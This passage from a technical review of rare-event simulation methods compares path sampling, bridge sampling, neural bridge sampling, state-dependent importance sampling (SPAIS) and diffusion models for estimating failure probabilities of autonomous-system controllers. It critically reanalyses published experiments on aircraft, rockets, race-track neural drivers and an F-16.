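d/dβ log z(β) = −∫ Δ(τ) · p(τ) · exp(−βΔ(τ)) dτ / z(β) = −E_β[Δ],

where E_β is the average over runs from p_β. Adding up these changes from β = 0 to infinity gives

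log μ = −∫₀^∞ E_β[Δ] dβ.

So −log μ is the area under the curve of the average miss distance. A Markov chain can estimate the height of the curve at any β without knowing z(β). In the drift example, the curve starts at 20 and falls almost in a straight line until β is near 0.8. A straight line from 20 down to zero at β = 0.8 would enclose an area of 8, and the real curve's tail beyond that line adds about 2.4. The total is 10.4, the value of −log(3.17 × 10⁻⁵).

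Physicists knew the method as *thermodynamic integration* long before statisticians adopted it. Gelman and Meng (1998), in *Simulating Normalizing Constants*, describe how they and the statistician Yosihiko Ogata each worked it out without knowing of the physics literature. They also analyse how to choose points along the path. Let θ label the points from 0 to 1, let U be the derivative of the log unnormalised density with respect to θ, and draw θ from a density ψ. The average of U/ψ over n independent draws then estimates log μ with variance

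(1/n) · (∫₀¹ E_θ[U²]/ψ(θ) dθ − (log μ)²).

The best ψ is proportional to the square root of E_θ[U²], so it puts more draws where U tends to be large.

### The NASA experiment

Lipkis and Agogino applied path sampling to their aircraft that drifts in altitude over five steps, for which the exact answer is 9.85 × 10⁻¹², or −25.34 as a natural logarithm. They set β = c/(−ln θ), where c is a constant, so that β rises from zero to infinity as θ goes from 0 to 1. Their procedure has five steps:

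1. Find the most likely failure with adaptive stress testing, which took 100,000 simulated runs.
2. Draw θ uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Run a Markov chain on p_β for 1,000 steps, starting from that failure.
4. Multiply the chain's average miss distance by −c/(θ · (ln θ)²), the factor that the change from β to θ requires.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 10,000 values of θ and average the results.

After about ten million runs, the estimated natural log of the failure probability was −25.48, with a standard error of 0.575. This corresponds to a failure probability of 8.6 × 10⁻¹². One standard error changes the probability by a factor of 1.8 in either direction, and the 95% interval runs from 2.8 × 10⁻¹² to 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹.

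They then repeated the experiment with 1,000 random seeds and divided each error by its estimated standard error. For a well-calibrated method, these standardised errors should have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their standard deviation was 1.023, but their mean was 0.695, so the method tends to overestimate μ. If the standardised errors are normal, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 89% of the time. Lipkis and Agogino suggest that the mean converges to ln 2, about 0.693, and leave formal analysis to future work. They call the estimator unbiased because its bias vanishes with more samples, but that property only makes it consistent.

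### Checking the formula

Drawing θ uniformly causes a problem near zero. The second moment of a single term at a given θ is

E_θ[U²] = c² · E_θ[Δ²] / (θ² · (ln θ)⁴).

As θ approaches 0, the penalty disappears and E_θ[Δ²] approaches its positive, unpenalized value, while the integral of 1/(θ² · (ln θ)⁴) diverges. Each term therefore has a finite mean but infinite variance, so the normal confidence interval has no formal basis.

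The divergence did not necessarily cause the observed bias. Among 10,000 uniform draws, the smallest θ is typically near 10⁻⁴. The part of the integral below that point is about 0.1, so a typical run overestimates log μ by roughly 0.1, which is less than a fifth of a standard error. About one run in a hundred includes a θ below 10⁻⁶, which lowers the estimate by about 0.5 or more.

The starting point of the chains may matter more. Every chain starts from a failure, where the miss distance is zero, and the algorithm discards no burn-in. This makes the average miss distance too small and the estimate of μ too large. A bias of 0.695 standard errors is about 0.4 on the log scale, or 1.6% of 25.3, so losing the equivalent of 16 steps out of 1,000 would be enough to produce it. But drawing more values of θ would not reduce this bias, which does not fit the suggestion that the bias stays proportional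 to the standard error. Experiments with longer chains or a discarded burn-in could settle the question.

Uniform draws are also inefficient. By a rough calculation, more than 90% of the variance in this experiment comes from θ between 0.9 and 0.98, but only 8% of the draws fall there. In that range, β rises from about 0.6 to 3.3 and the chains move from fairly ordinary runs to failures. Drawing β from the density 1/(2(1 + β)^(3/2)) instead would make the variance finite and reduce the standard error to about 0.2 for the same number of runs.

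Lipkis and Agogino used ten million runs to sample failures of their second system, the drone with the faulty controller, but did not report a failure probability. The sampled failures still showed asymmetries from the reinforcement learning that supplied the chains' starting points, a sign that the chains had not fully mixed.

In *Adaptive Path Sampling in Metastable Posterior Distributions*, Yao, Cademartori and colleagues (2020) automate the choice of path for Bayesian models in the statistics program Stan. Their method repeatedly adjusts the path to close gaps between the starting distribution and the target, and they combine it with a sampler designed for distributions with several modes.

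### Bridge sampling

Path sampling estimates the slope of log z at many points. *Bridge sampling* estimates the ratio of two constants directly, using samples from both distributions. Suppose that ρ₀ and ρ₁ are unscaled densities with constants z₀ and z₁, and choose a third density ρ_B between them with constant z_B. Importance sampling from each side gives

E₀[ρ_B/ρ₀] = z_B/z₀ and E₁[ρ_B/ρ₁] = z_B/z₁.

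Dividing the first average by the second cancels z_B and leaves z₁/z₀. Nobody has to draw samples from the bridge itself.

Using an intermediate distribution, or bridge, reduces the variance because the bridge overlaps both of the distributions being compared. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 4 apart, estimating the ratio of normalizing constants from samples of only one has a relative variance of about 8.9 million per sample. A bridge proportional to the geometric mean √(ρ₀ρ₁) reduces this to about 107 with one sample from each distribution. The physicist Charles Bennett derived the method in 1976, and Meng and Wong developed its statistical theory twenty years later in *Simulating Ratios of Normalizing Constants via a Simple Identity*. The best possible bridge depends on the unknown ratio, so they compute it iteratively.

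A single bridge from the nominal distribution p to the failure distribution gives no improvement over plain Monte Carlo. The geometric mean of p and p restricted to failures is again p restricted to failures, so the estimate reduces to the share of nominal runs that fail. The method needs overlapping intermediate distributions, with one bridge between each adjacent pair. Gelman and Meng show that path sampling is the limit of infinitely many bridges.

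### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha and colleagues built a complete algorithm around this idea in 2020. Its intermediate distributions have the same exponential penalty, p(τ) · exp(−βΔ(τ)), but a population of runs now moves from one value of β to the next:

1. Draw N trajectories from the nominal distribution and set β = 0.
2. Raise β as far as possible while the average of exp(−(increase in β) · Δ) over the population stays at or above a fixed value α, here 0.3. In the last round, raise it only until a chosen share s of the runs should fail.
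3. Resample the population with these exponential factors as weights, so that runs close to failure multiply and distant ones tend to disappear.
4. Move every run by several Hamiltonian Monte Carlo steps on the new distribution.
5. Train a neural network that maps the new population to an approximately standard normal distribution.
6. Estimate the ratio of the new constant to the old one by bridge sampling between the mapped populations.
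7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until the share s fails, then multiply all the ratios by the share that actually fails.

With large populations and s = 1/3, the drift example takes eight rounds, and β rises from about 0.06 after the first to about 1.1 after the last. As in subset simulation, the number of rounds grows only with −log μ.

The Hamiltonian steps use the gradient of the failure score to push runs toward failure, more strongly as β grows, and use the nominal distribution to keep them plausible. Hamiltonian motion preserves volume, so it needs no correction for compressing or stretching regions of the space. Simply moving each run along the gradient would need that correction, which requires second derivatives of the simulator.

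The neural network in step 5 is a *normalising flow*, a flexible, invertible function whose effect on volume is easy to compute. Mapping both populations to nearly the same normal distribution increases their overlap without changing the ratio of their constants. *Warp Bridge Sampling* (Meng and Schilling, 2002) had introduced this idea with simpler transformations. The flow also helps the Markov chains, because a round normal distribution is easier to explore than a thin, curved region.

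### The error bound and its assumption

The precision of each bridge depends on the overlap between neighbouring distributions,

G = ∫ √(p_{k−1}(τ) · p_k(τ)) dτ,

where both densities have total one. G is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for separate ones. Each of the two averages in a bridge has a relative variance of (1/G² − 1)/N. Neighbouring bridges share a population, which adds at most 2/N per pair, and the final share of failures adds at most 2/N if s is at least 1/3. If 1/G² never exceeds D over K rounds, the sum gives

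relative mean-square error ≤ 2KD/N.

The relative mean-square error is the average of (μ̂/μ − 1)², so its square root is comparable to a relative error. For the version without a flow, the rule for raising β limits D. The exponential factors never exceed 1, so their square roots are at least as large as the factors. Therefore G² is at least α, and D is at most 1/0.3, or 3.3. With N = 1,000 and ten rounds, the bound on the relative mean-square error is 0.067, which corresponds to a relative error of about 26%.

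Sinha and colleagues prove the result for large N and well-mixed chains, meaning the runs in each population must be practically independent of each other and of the previous population. Eight or ten Hamiltonian steps may not achieve this. If a population loses a failure mode, it can still overlap well with neighbouring populations, so an error estimate computed from its members will not reflect the loss. With a flow, the proof also assumes that training finds the best possible network, which they describe as difficult to satisfy for deep networks.

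### The 2020 experiments

The experiments covered two rocket designs, three neural-network controllers (the verified MountainCar network and two drivers for a simulated race track), and an artificial problem with two random inputs. Each method ran ten trials, with the same number of simulator calls per estimate (71,000 to 111,000, depending on the system). The table gives relative mean-square errors. The "expected" column gives the error from the plain Monte Carlo formula for the same number of calls, and the last column gives the bound 2KD/N for the version without a flow.

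| System (μ) | Plain, measured | Plain, expected | Splitting | Bridge without flow | Full method | Bound without flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial (3.6 × 10⁻⁶) | 1.18 | 2.50 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| MountainCar (1.6 × 10⁻⁵) | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.067 |
| Rocket 1 (2.3 × 10⁻⁵) | 1.10 | 0.48 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| Rocket 2 (2.4 × 10⁻⁴) | 0.087 | 0.059 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.047 |
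| AttentionAgent (about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵) | 1.09 | 0.44 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.060 |
| WorldModel (about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶) | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.067 |

On the MountainCar network, which has only 337 weights, splitting had a relative mean-square error of 0.54 over ten trials, compared with 0.24 for plain Monte Carlo and 0.09 for the full method. Sinha and colleagues attribute the poor results of splitting and the simple bridge to slow mixing in the irregular failure region. But ten trials are very few, and plain Monte Carlo's error in them was well below its expected value of 0.62, so splitting is probably about as accurate as plain Monte Carlo. The full method's error was clearly lower than both the observed and expected errors of plain Monte Carlo, although its root-mean-square error was still about 31% of the true probability.

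The Markov chains in splitting also had little chance to mix, because the budget allowed only ten steps for each replaced run. Webb and colleagues had used 1,000 steps per level on their classifiers.

The simple bridge's error stayed within its bound on the artificial problem and both rockets. It exceeded the bound on all three neural-network controllers, by a factor of about 6 on MountainCar and 12 to 15 on the race track. The ten trials are noisy and the bound holds only for large N, but gaps of this size suggest that the chains mixed poorly. The flow reduced the errors considerably. Three systems are too few to tell whether the networks themselves make mixing harder, since the simulated machines differ as well.

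The rocket problem has 100 random inputs, five for each second of a 20-second descent through gusty wind. A failure is a landing more than 15 metres from the centre of the pad. The two designs differ in the strength of their course-correcting booster thrusters, which can deliver up to 15% of the main engine's thrust on Rocket 1 and 10% on Rocket 2. The question was whether either design fails more often than once in 100,000 landings. Both methods could show that Rocket 2 exceeds this rate, but only the full method could show it for Rocket 1. Rocket 1's true failure rate is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, and Rocket 2's is about ten times as high. The sampled failures came mainly from gusts at high and medium altitude, and Rocket 2's failures were more alike than Rocket 1's.

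The two race-track drivers control a car from images. AttentionAgent selects the most relevant patches of each image, and WorldModel compresses the image and predicts what comes next. The random inputs are 24 numbers that determine the shape of the track. The simulator contains a graphics renderer and provides no gradients, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a *surrogate*, a statistical model of the score that is quick to evaluate and differentiate, and retrained it on the latest simulations. The accept-or-reject step still uses the real score, so an inaccurate surrogate makes the chain less efficient but does not change the distribution it samples from.

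The full method separated the two drivers at rewards below 160, where plain Monte Carlo could not, but the accuracy of its estimates is uncertain. The reference values came from only two million plain runs, so the race-track figures in the table measure the spread between trials but not systematic error. A method that missed one of AttentionAgent's two failure modes in every trial could still have a small spread. Relative to the expected error of plain Monte Carlo, the gain is also only about twofold for AttentionAgent, compared with nearly 50-fold for Rocket 1.

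The comparison counts a call that returns both a score and its gradient as one simulation. This is reasonable for the race track, where the surrogate supplies the gradients, but it favors the method elsewhere. In Dawson and Fan's experiments, computing gradients typically made a run take two to three times as long. But the method can move all 1,000 runs in parallel, while splitting in this setup replaced only about 80 to 90 at a time.

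### Later uses and comparisons

*Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) describes neural bridge sampling as more accurate than plain Monte Carlo and splitting, but objects that such methods vary only the scenario, not the behaviour of the learned component within it. A controller may respond differently to the same scenario, for example because its perception is noisy. The objection applies to the experiments but not to the mathematics, because the controller's randomness can count as a disturbance.

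Four years after the race-track experiments, Delecki and colleagues returned to importance sampling for black-box systems, using a proposal that adapts to the state at each step. Lipkis and Agogino use the same exponential penalty as Sinha and colleagues but do not compare the two methods. On their aircraft problem, a simple bridge with α = 0.3, 1,000 runs and ten steps per round would take 21 rounds and about 211,000 simulations. If the chains mixed well, its relative error would be at most about 37% according to the bound, whereas the path sampling estimate was uncertain by a factor of 1.8 after ten million runs.

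## Building the proposal from a Markov chain

A Markov chain samples failures but does not reveal μ, and importance sampling estimates μ but needs a good proposal. An engineer can combine the two by using the chain's failures to decide where the proposal should put its density:

1. Run a Markov chain on the failure distribution q*, or on an approximation of it, and keep the trajectories it visits.
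2. Fit a density q̂ to these trajectories that is easy to sample from and to compute.
3. Draw N fresh, independent trajectories from q̂, simulate them, and compute the importance sampling estimate with the weights p/q̂.

### Why a poor chain costs variance and not bias

The chain's own trajectories do not enter the estimate. Once q̂ is fixed, step 3 is ordinary importance sampling, so

E[μ̂ | q̂] = μ

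for every q̂ that is positive on all failures that p can produce. The mean is μ whichever proposal the chain leads to, so the estimate is unbiased even if the chain has not converged and its states are correlated. The quality of the chain affects only the variance, which is the average of the usual importance sampling variance over all the proposals that might have resulted:

Var(μ̂) = E[Var(μ̂ | q̂)].

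In the drift example, suppose we run the random-walk chain with σ = 0.2, average each of the 25 pushes over the chain, and use the averages as the means of a normal proposal with standard deviation 1. A perfect chain would give a mean of 0.845 for every push, and reaching a 10% error would take about 450 fresh runs. The real chain gets the total drift about right, but it produces only one effectively independent value of each push per 250 steps, so the individual means scatter around 0.845. This scatter needlessly shifts the proposal in the 24 directions that do not change the total drift. With n independent values per push, the shift multiplies the second moment of the estimate by about exp(24/n).

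| Chain steps | Independent values per push | Fresh runs for 10% relative error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 222,000 | 223,000 |
| 2,500 | 10 | 6,000 | 8,500 |
| 4,000 | 16 | 2,400 | 6,400 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 900 | 10,900 |
| 100,000 | 400 | 480 | 100,500 |

The totals don't include the runs needed to find a first failure. Even so, a mediocre chain of 4,000 steps reduces the number of runs from 3.16 million to a few thousand.

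A chain that misses a failure mode is more dangerous. In the two-sided drift problem, a chain that stays on the right gives a proposal with a typical drift of 21. The estimate is formally unbiased because this proposal has positive density everywhere, but a run drawn from it fails on the left with probability about 10⁻¹⁶, so practically every estimate will be half the true value. Even a defensive mixture would find the missing failures only at the rate of plain Monte Carlo. Separately, the finite-sample guarantee that Dietrich and colleagues derive for importance sampling depends on how the estimator treats the weights.

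### Kernel densities

Au and Beck proposed this combination in *A New Adaptive Importance Sampling Scheme for Reliability Calculations* (1999). They ran a Metropolis chain on the failure distribution and fitted a *kernel density* to its states. A kernel density is an average of m small bumps, one centred on each sampled failure, so it can follow a failure region of almost any shape. The engineer does not have to choose a family of distributions that suits the problem.

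In 2003, Au and Beck concluded in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions* that proposals built from random samples generally do not work when there are many inputs. The drift example shows one reason. Suppose each bump is normal with standard deviation h in every direction. If h is 0.71 or less, the variance of the estimate is infinite for any finite number of bumps, because the bumps fall off too fast compared with the nominal density. If h is larger, the proposal is too wide in every direction that doesn't affect failure. Even with an unlimited number of sampled failures, this multiplies the second moment by at least 1.06 for each such direction. The total factor is about 4 for 25 pushes and more than 100,000 for 200.

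Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use kernel densities for simulators so slow that only a few hundred runs are practical. They fit a Gaussian process instead of running a Markov chain. The Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the score of an untested input and the uncertainty of that prediction. They use it to calculate each input's probability of failing, then fit the kernel density to the nominal density multiplied by that probability. They also mix in some of the nominal distribution so that the method keeps exploring. Each simulation improves both the model and the estimate, whereas earlier methods used separate runs for each. They prove that the proposal converges to q* and that the method will eventually sample every region. These results give little assurance for a few hundred runs if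 an undiscovered failure mode has a probability of 10⁻⁵.

### The chain's own transition density

Botev, L'Ecuyer and Tuffin (2011), in *An Importance Sampling Method Based on a One-Step Look-Ahead Density*, replace the bumps with the *transition density* κ(y | x) of a Markov chain, the density of the next state y when the current state is x. Given m sampled failures X₁ to X_m, the proposal is

q̂(y) = (1/m) · Σ κ(y | Xᵢ).

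A draw from q̂ is made by picking one of the sampled failures at random and taking one step of the chain from it. If the sampled failures follow q*, the next states do too, because q* is the chain's stationary distribution. The average of q̂ over all possible samples is therefore q*, and, unlike a kernel density, the proposal does not become too wide.

Botev and colleagues use *Gibbs sampling* so that κ has a formula. Gibbs sampling redraws the random inputs one at a time, each from its distribution given the current values of the others. In the drift example, if the other 24 pushes add up to 19.5, the remaining push must be at least 0.5, so the sampler draws it from a standard normal distribution restricted to values above 0.5. The transition density κ is the product of 25 such restricted densities, each with a simple formula.

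Their main test uses a network of 20 nodes and 30 links in the shape of a dodecahedron. Each link fails independently with probability ε, and the aim is to estimate the probability that two given nodes, A and B, become disconnected. The first stage used adaptive splitting to produce only 20 failures. The second stage used 10,000 runs, half of them from the nominal distribution. The cross-entropy method also used 10,000 runs, with an independent exponential distribution for each link.

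| Link failure probability ε | Estimate | Estimated relative error | Estimated relative error, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.98 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0% | 63% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.02 × 10⁻¹² | 1.3% | 68% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.01 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.1% | 98% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.97 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.2% | 87% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.98 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.2% | 63% |

A simple calculation confirms the estimates. Every node has three links, and the most likely way to separate A from B is for all three links at A or all three at B to fail. The probability of separation is therefore close to 2ε³, and all five estimates are within 1.5% of this. The 20 sampled failures for each estimate must have included some that isolated A and some that isolated B. If all of them had isolated A, the estimate would have been about ε³, with an equally small reported error.

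The errors are also close to the lowest possible. Even if q̂ were identical to q*, drawing half of the runs from the nominal distribution would leave a relative error of 1%. The true cross-entropy errors, however, could be much larger than the estimates of 63% to 98%. An error estimated from the runs cannot exceed 100%, the value it takes when a single run carries all the weight, and these estimates mean that only one to three runs effectively counted.

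### Why controllers rarely allow this

In the network example, the sampler can find each conditional distribution with a quick check. If repairing a link would reconnect A and B, the link must stay failed. Otherwise, the sampler redraws it from its nominal distribution. There is no such check for a neural-network controller, because changing the disturbance at step 5 changes the controller's outputs at every later step, and the values that lead to failure may form several separate intervals. Finding them requires simulating the run again with many different values.

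Computing the proposal's density q̂ also requires these conditional distributions. For 10,000 fresh runs, 20 sampled failures and 25 disturbances, it takes five million of them. For a black box, each would require several simulations, so the total would exceed the 3.16 million runs that plain Monte Carlo needs in the drift example.

A Metropolis–Hastings chain does not need the conditional distributions, but it often rejects its candidate and stays where it is. Its transition distribution therefore puts positive probability on the current trajectory, and that probability is again unknown without further simulations. The engineer does know the density g(τ′ | τ) from which the chain draws candidates before accepting or rejecting them.

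Schuster and Klebanov (2020), in *Markov Chain Importance Sampling*, build on this density. Botev and colleagues had used the same name for their own method, but the two differ. Schuster and Klebanov draw no fresh samples and instead reuse all K candidates that the chain has already simulated, including the rejected ones. For the failure distribution, their estimate of the normalising constant becomes

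μ̂ = (1/K) · Σ 1{f(Yₖ) ≥ γ} · p(Yₖ)/ĝ(Yₖ), with ĝ(y) = (1/K) · Σ g(y | Xⱼ),

where Yₖ is the candidate at step k and Xⱼ the chain's state at step j. The method takes no extra simulations, although computing ĝ for every candidate takes K² density evaluations. A related method, layered adaptive importance sampling, does draw new samples around the chain's states and so needs about twice as many simulations.

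The estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, because the candidates depend on one another and on the states used to compute ĝ. Schuster and Klebanov prove convergence for a version that uses the exact long-run density of the candidates, which is rarely available. They tested the practical version on distributions with three to six dimensions, where it was often much more accurate than the usual average over the chain for the same computing time.

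With many disturbances, the estimate of μ can be far too low. In the drift example with σ = 0.2 and 10,000 steps, each candidate is close to a few neighbouring states of the chain and far from all the others. The density ĝ therefore consists of narrow peaks around states the chain has visited. The candidates lie on these peaks, so their weights are far too small, and the estimate would typically be below 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

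### Proposals that respond to the state

A run of a few hundred steps can have more than a thousand random inputs, which is too many for any of these fitted densities. But the inputs arrive one step at a time, and the system's state often summarises what matters about the past. A *state-dependent proposal* q_θ(x | s) gives a distribution for the next disturbance x given the current state s. A small neural network can learn this function, and the weight of a run is still a product of one ratio per step.

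Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, use the formula for the ideal proposal of this kind. Let V(s) be the probability of failure from state s, and suppose that the disturbance fully determines the next state s′. Then

q*(x | s) = p(x | s) · V(s′)/V(s).

Under the ideal proposal, a disturbance that doubles the chance of failure becomes twice as likely. In the two-sided drift problem, if a vehicle has drifted by 1 to the right after the first step, about 85% of its failures are on the right. If it has drifted by 5 after five steps, practically all of them are. The ideal proposal therefore pushes the vehicle further in the direction it has already drifted. A single function that sets the push from the state can cover both failure modes, whereas a proposal with a fixed mean push has to favour one side.

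The function V is unknown, since its value at the start is μ, the quantity being estimated. Corso and colleagues tried two methods that don't require knowing V in advance. Their policy-gradient method adjusts q_θ directly with the weighted cross-entropy update and a gradually rising threshold. Their value-based method first learns an approximation of V. They tested both on a pendulum with a simple rule-based controller, in ten trials of 50,000 runs each. Each run had 20 time steps, and the failure probability was 1.96 × 10⁻⁵.

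With a single proposal, the policy-gradient estimates were off by 51% on average and almost always too low, because the proposal covered only one of the two directions in which the pendulum falls. With two proposals, each covering one direction, the error dropped to 10%, and with four it was 14%. The value-based method had errors of 56%, 30% and 34% with one, two and four proposals. Adding a share of nominal runs did not help, because these never produced a failure. In early experiments, neither method worked when each step had many disturbances.

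### SPAIS

Delecki and colleagues combine a state-dependent proposal with a Markov chain in a method called *State-dependent Proposal Adaptive Importance Sampling*, or SPAIS. The proposal is a normal distribution whose mean and covariance are the outputs of two neural networks, each with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The method works as follows:

1. Train the networks to reproduce the nominal disturbances. Simulate N trajectories, which become the starting states of N parallel chains, and store their scores and importance weights in a pool.
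2. Simulate N candidates from the current proposal and add their scores and weights to the pool.
3. For each chain, accept the candidate τ′ in place of the current trajectory τ with probability min(1, w̃(τ′)/w̃(τ)), where w̃ is the importance weight times a smoothed failure indicator.
4. Adjust the networks by gradient descent to increase the sum of log q_θ(x_t | s_t) over all steps of the N current trajectories.
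5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then compute the importance sampling estimate from the whole pool.

Step 3 is an independence Metropolis–Hastings move. The smoothed indicator is 1/(1 + exp(−(f(τ) − γ)/β)), with β = 0.01 in all experiments. The smoothing lets the chains start from safe runs. When two runs are both well short of the threshold and one is 0.1 closer to failure, its smoothed indicator is about 22,000 times larger. Early in training, each chain therefore mostly keeps the run that has come closest to failure so far.

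Steps 3 and 4 together are called *Markov score ascent*. Like the cross-entropy method, it minimises the forward divergence from the failure distribution, here in its smoothed form. The cross-entropy method fits the proposal to a weighted batch, and with hundreds of inputs, a few runs can carry nearly all the weight. Markov score ascent uses the chains instead of weights, so all N current trajectories count equally in the fit.

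The smoothing and the imperfect chains affect only the fit of the proposal. The final estimate uses the exact failure indicator and computes each run's weight from the proposal that generated that run. That proposal depends only on earlier runs, so every term in the sum has mean μ and the pooled estimate is unbiased. In the published pseudocode, a trajectory retained in step 3 keeps the weight it had under an older proposal. This makes the move only approximately Metropolis–Hastings, which also increases the variance of the estimate but does not bias it.

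The disadvantage of pooling is that it includes runs from the early proposals, which are close to the nominal distribution. A failure in one of these runs has a weight near 1 and adds 1/50,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, to the estimate. For a system with μ near 2 × 10⁻⁵, this doubles the estimate. If 1,000 of the runs are nearly nominal, such a failure occurs in about 2% of trials, so an experiment with ten trials will probably not include one. Weighting each run by the mixture of all proposals, as Renganathan and Booth do, would limit the effect of these failures. But later proposals depend on earlier runs, so the simple argument for unbiasedness would no longer hold.

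### Results on four systems

Delecki and colleagues compared SPAIS with plain Monte Carlo, using 50,000 runs per trial for each. They also compared it with a cross-entropy method that ignores the state and with the policy-gradient method of Corso and colleagues. The table gives the average size of the error over ten trials, with the average signed error in brackets. A negative sign means the estimates were too low on average.

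| System | μ | Random inputs | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 81% (−39%) | 53% (−54%) | 47% (−41%) | 6% (−4%) |
| Pedestrian crossing | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 500 | 28% (+15%) | 22% (−22%) | 41% (−26%) | 9% (−2%) |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 54% (+30%) | 26% (−18%) | 91% (−91%) | 18% (−5%) |
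| F-16 ground avoidance | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,200 | 74% (+39%) | 113% (+63%) | 94% (−91%) | 9% (+6%) |

SPAIS had the smallest error on every system. On the pendulum, the cross-entropy proposal used only negative torques and found only one of the two directions in which the pendulum can fall, while SPAIS applied torque in whichever direction the pendulum had begun to fall. In the collision avoidance test, the cross-entropy proposal sampled more intruding aircraft approaching from below than from above, while SPAIS sampled both equally. In the F-16 failures that SPAIS found, the error in the measured roll angle grows just before the aircraft should pull up, which delays the manoeuvre.

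The reference values limit how precisely these errors can be known. Each value comes from ten million plain runs, with only about 196, 590, 223 and 659 failures respectively, so the reference probabilities are uncertain by about 7%, 4%, 7% and 4%. The average signed errors of SPAIS are 2% to 6% in size, too small to distinguish a real bias from an error in the reference value. The pendulum's 6% average error is also no larger than the uncertainty of its reference value.

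SPAIS's advantage over reinforcement learning on the pendulum is also less clear than the table suggests. The policy-gradient method's 47% error is close to the 51% that Corso and colleagues reported for a single proposal on the same problem. With two proposals and the same number of runs, their method had an error of 10%, which is hard to distinguish from SPAIS's 6% given these reference values. However, SPAIS needed only one proposal, and it handled the 1,200 inputs of the F-16, where the policy-gradient method almost always gave an estimate that was far too low.

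The pendulum, the car and the F-16 have hand-written controllers, so these results provide little evidence about neural networks. The aircraft collision avoidance system comes from a project on detecting aircraft in camera images, but the experiment assumed perfect perception and so excluded any errors an image-recognition network might make.

### Mixtures, flows and diffusion models

Helal and Elvira's *subset adaptive importance sampling* also yields a probability but needs no Markov chain. At each level, the method draws samples from several normal distributions, raises the threshold, and assigns each sample to the distribution that gives it the highest density. It then refits each distribution to the samples assigned to it. The final estimate combines all levels but gives the early ones exponentially less influence, which reduces the effect of early failures with large weights.

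One test uses the drift example with a threshold 3.5 standard deviations out, so μ is 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ for any number of inputs. With 80 inputs, the two versions of the method estimated μ as 2.13 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.52 × 10⁻⁴, with relative spreads of 6.5% and 5.2%. An older combination of subset simulation and importance sampling gave 5.56 × 10⁻¹². The new method used roughly 105,000 to 135,000 evaluations. With that many, plain Monte Carlo would have a relative error of about 19%. All four test problems are short formulas, so the results do not show how the method would perform on a simulated controller.

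Normal distributions fit curved failure regions poorly, so other methods use neural networks, which are more flexible. A normalising flow can serve as a proposal because its density is computable. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) trains several flows at once and makes them repel one another so they spread over different failure modes. The method reserves some samples for exploration and estimates μ with importance weights. It does not need gradients of the failure score or previously known failures.

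A *diffusion model* is a neural network that turns random noise into a realistic sample through many small denoising steps. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained such models to generate sensor errors that make a simulated car collide with another vehicle at an intersection. They trained a separate model for each direction from which the other vehicle can arrive. In each round of training, the model generates 256 sequences of errors, the simulator runs them, and the model trains on those that came closest to a collision.

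| Other vehicle from | Plain runs | Failure probability | Failing share, diffusion | Failing share, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707 million | 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 21% | 0% | 0.80 | none |
| North | 2.5 million | 7.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 50 million | 2.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 11 million | 9.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

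Coverage measures how much of the variety in real failures the generated failures reproduce, up to a maximum of 1. Wang and colleagues could measure it only because they had spent three weeks on a computer cluster collecting more than 1,000 plain Monte Carlo failures for each direction. The diffusion models covered much more of the variety than the cross-entropy method, although the model for vehicles from the west reproduced less than half of it.

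The failure probabilities in the table come from the plain runs, not the diffusion models. A model's collision rate of 21% is not enough to work out the rate of 1.45 in a million found in the plain runs. Importance weights would require the density of each generated sequence, which has no simple formula because the same sequence can arise through countless series of denoising steps. The training also uses no weights or acceptance rule to keep the samples in proportion to their nominal probability. The proportions would be right if the network learned each round perfectly, but nothing corrects its errors.

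Samples can be enough for finding and diagnosing failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* uses diffusion-based sampling and adaptive stress testing on a self-driving truck system, then looks for patterns of sensor noise that many of the failures share. An engineer who also wants to estimate μ could fit a density to the generated failures, draw new runs from it, and weight them, as Au and Beck did with the states of a Markov chain.

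## Bias and the trustworthiness of error bars

Engineers usually report an estimate of μ with a standard error computed from the same runs. If those runs miss half of the failures, the standard error doesn't account for the missed ones either. A statistician may call such an estimate unbiased even though it is almost always far too low, because people use "bias" for several different problems.

### Five meanings of bias

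Bias is the difference between the average estimate over all possible repetitions and the true value, E[μ̂] − μ. Importance sampling is unbiased if the proposal covers every possible failure, but engineers sometimes accept some bias to lower the variance. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) discusses a method that caps every weight at √N times the average weight. The cap guarantees a finite variance, but it makes the largest weights too small, which biases both the estimate and its reported error.

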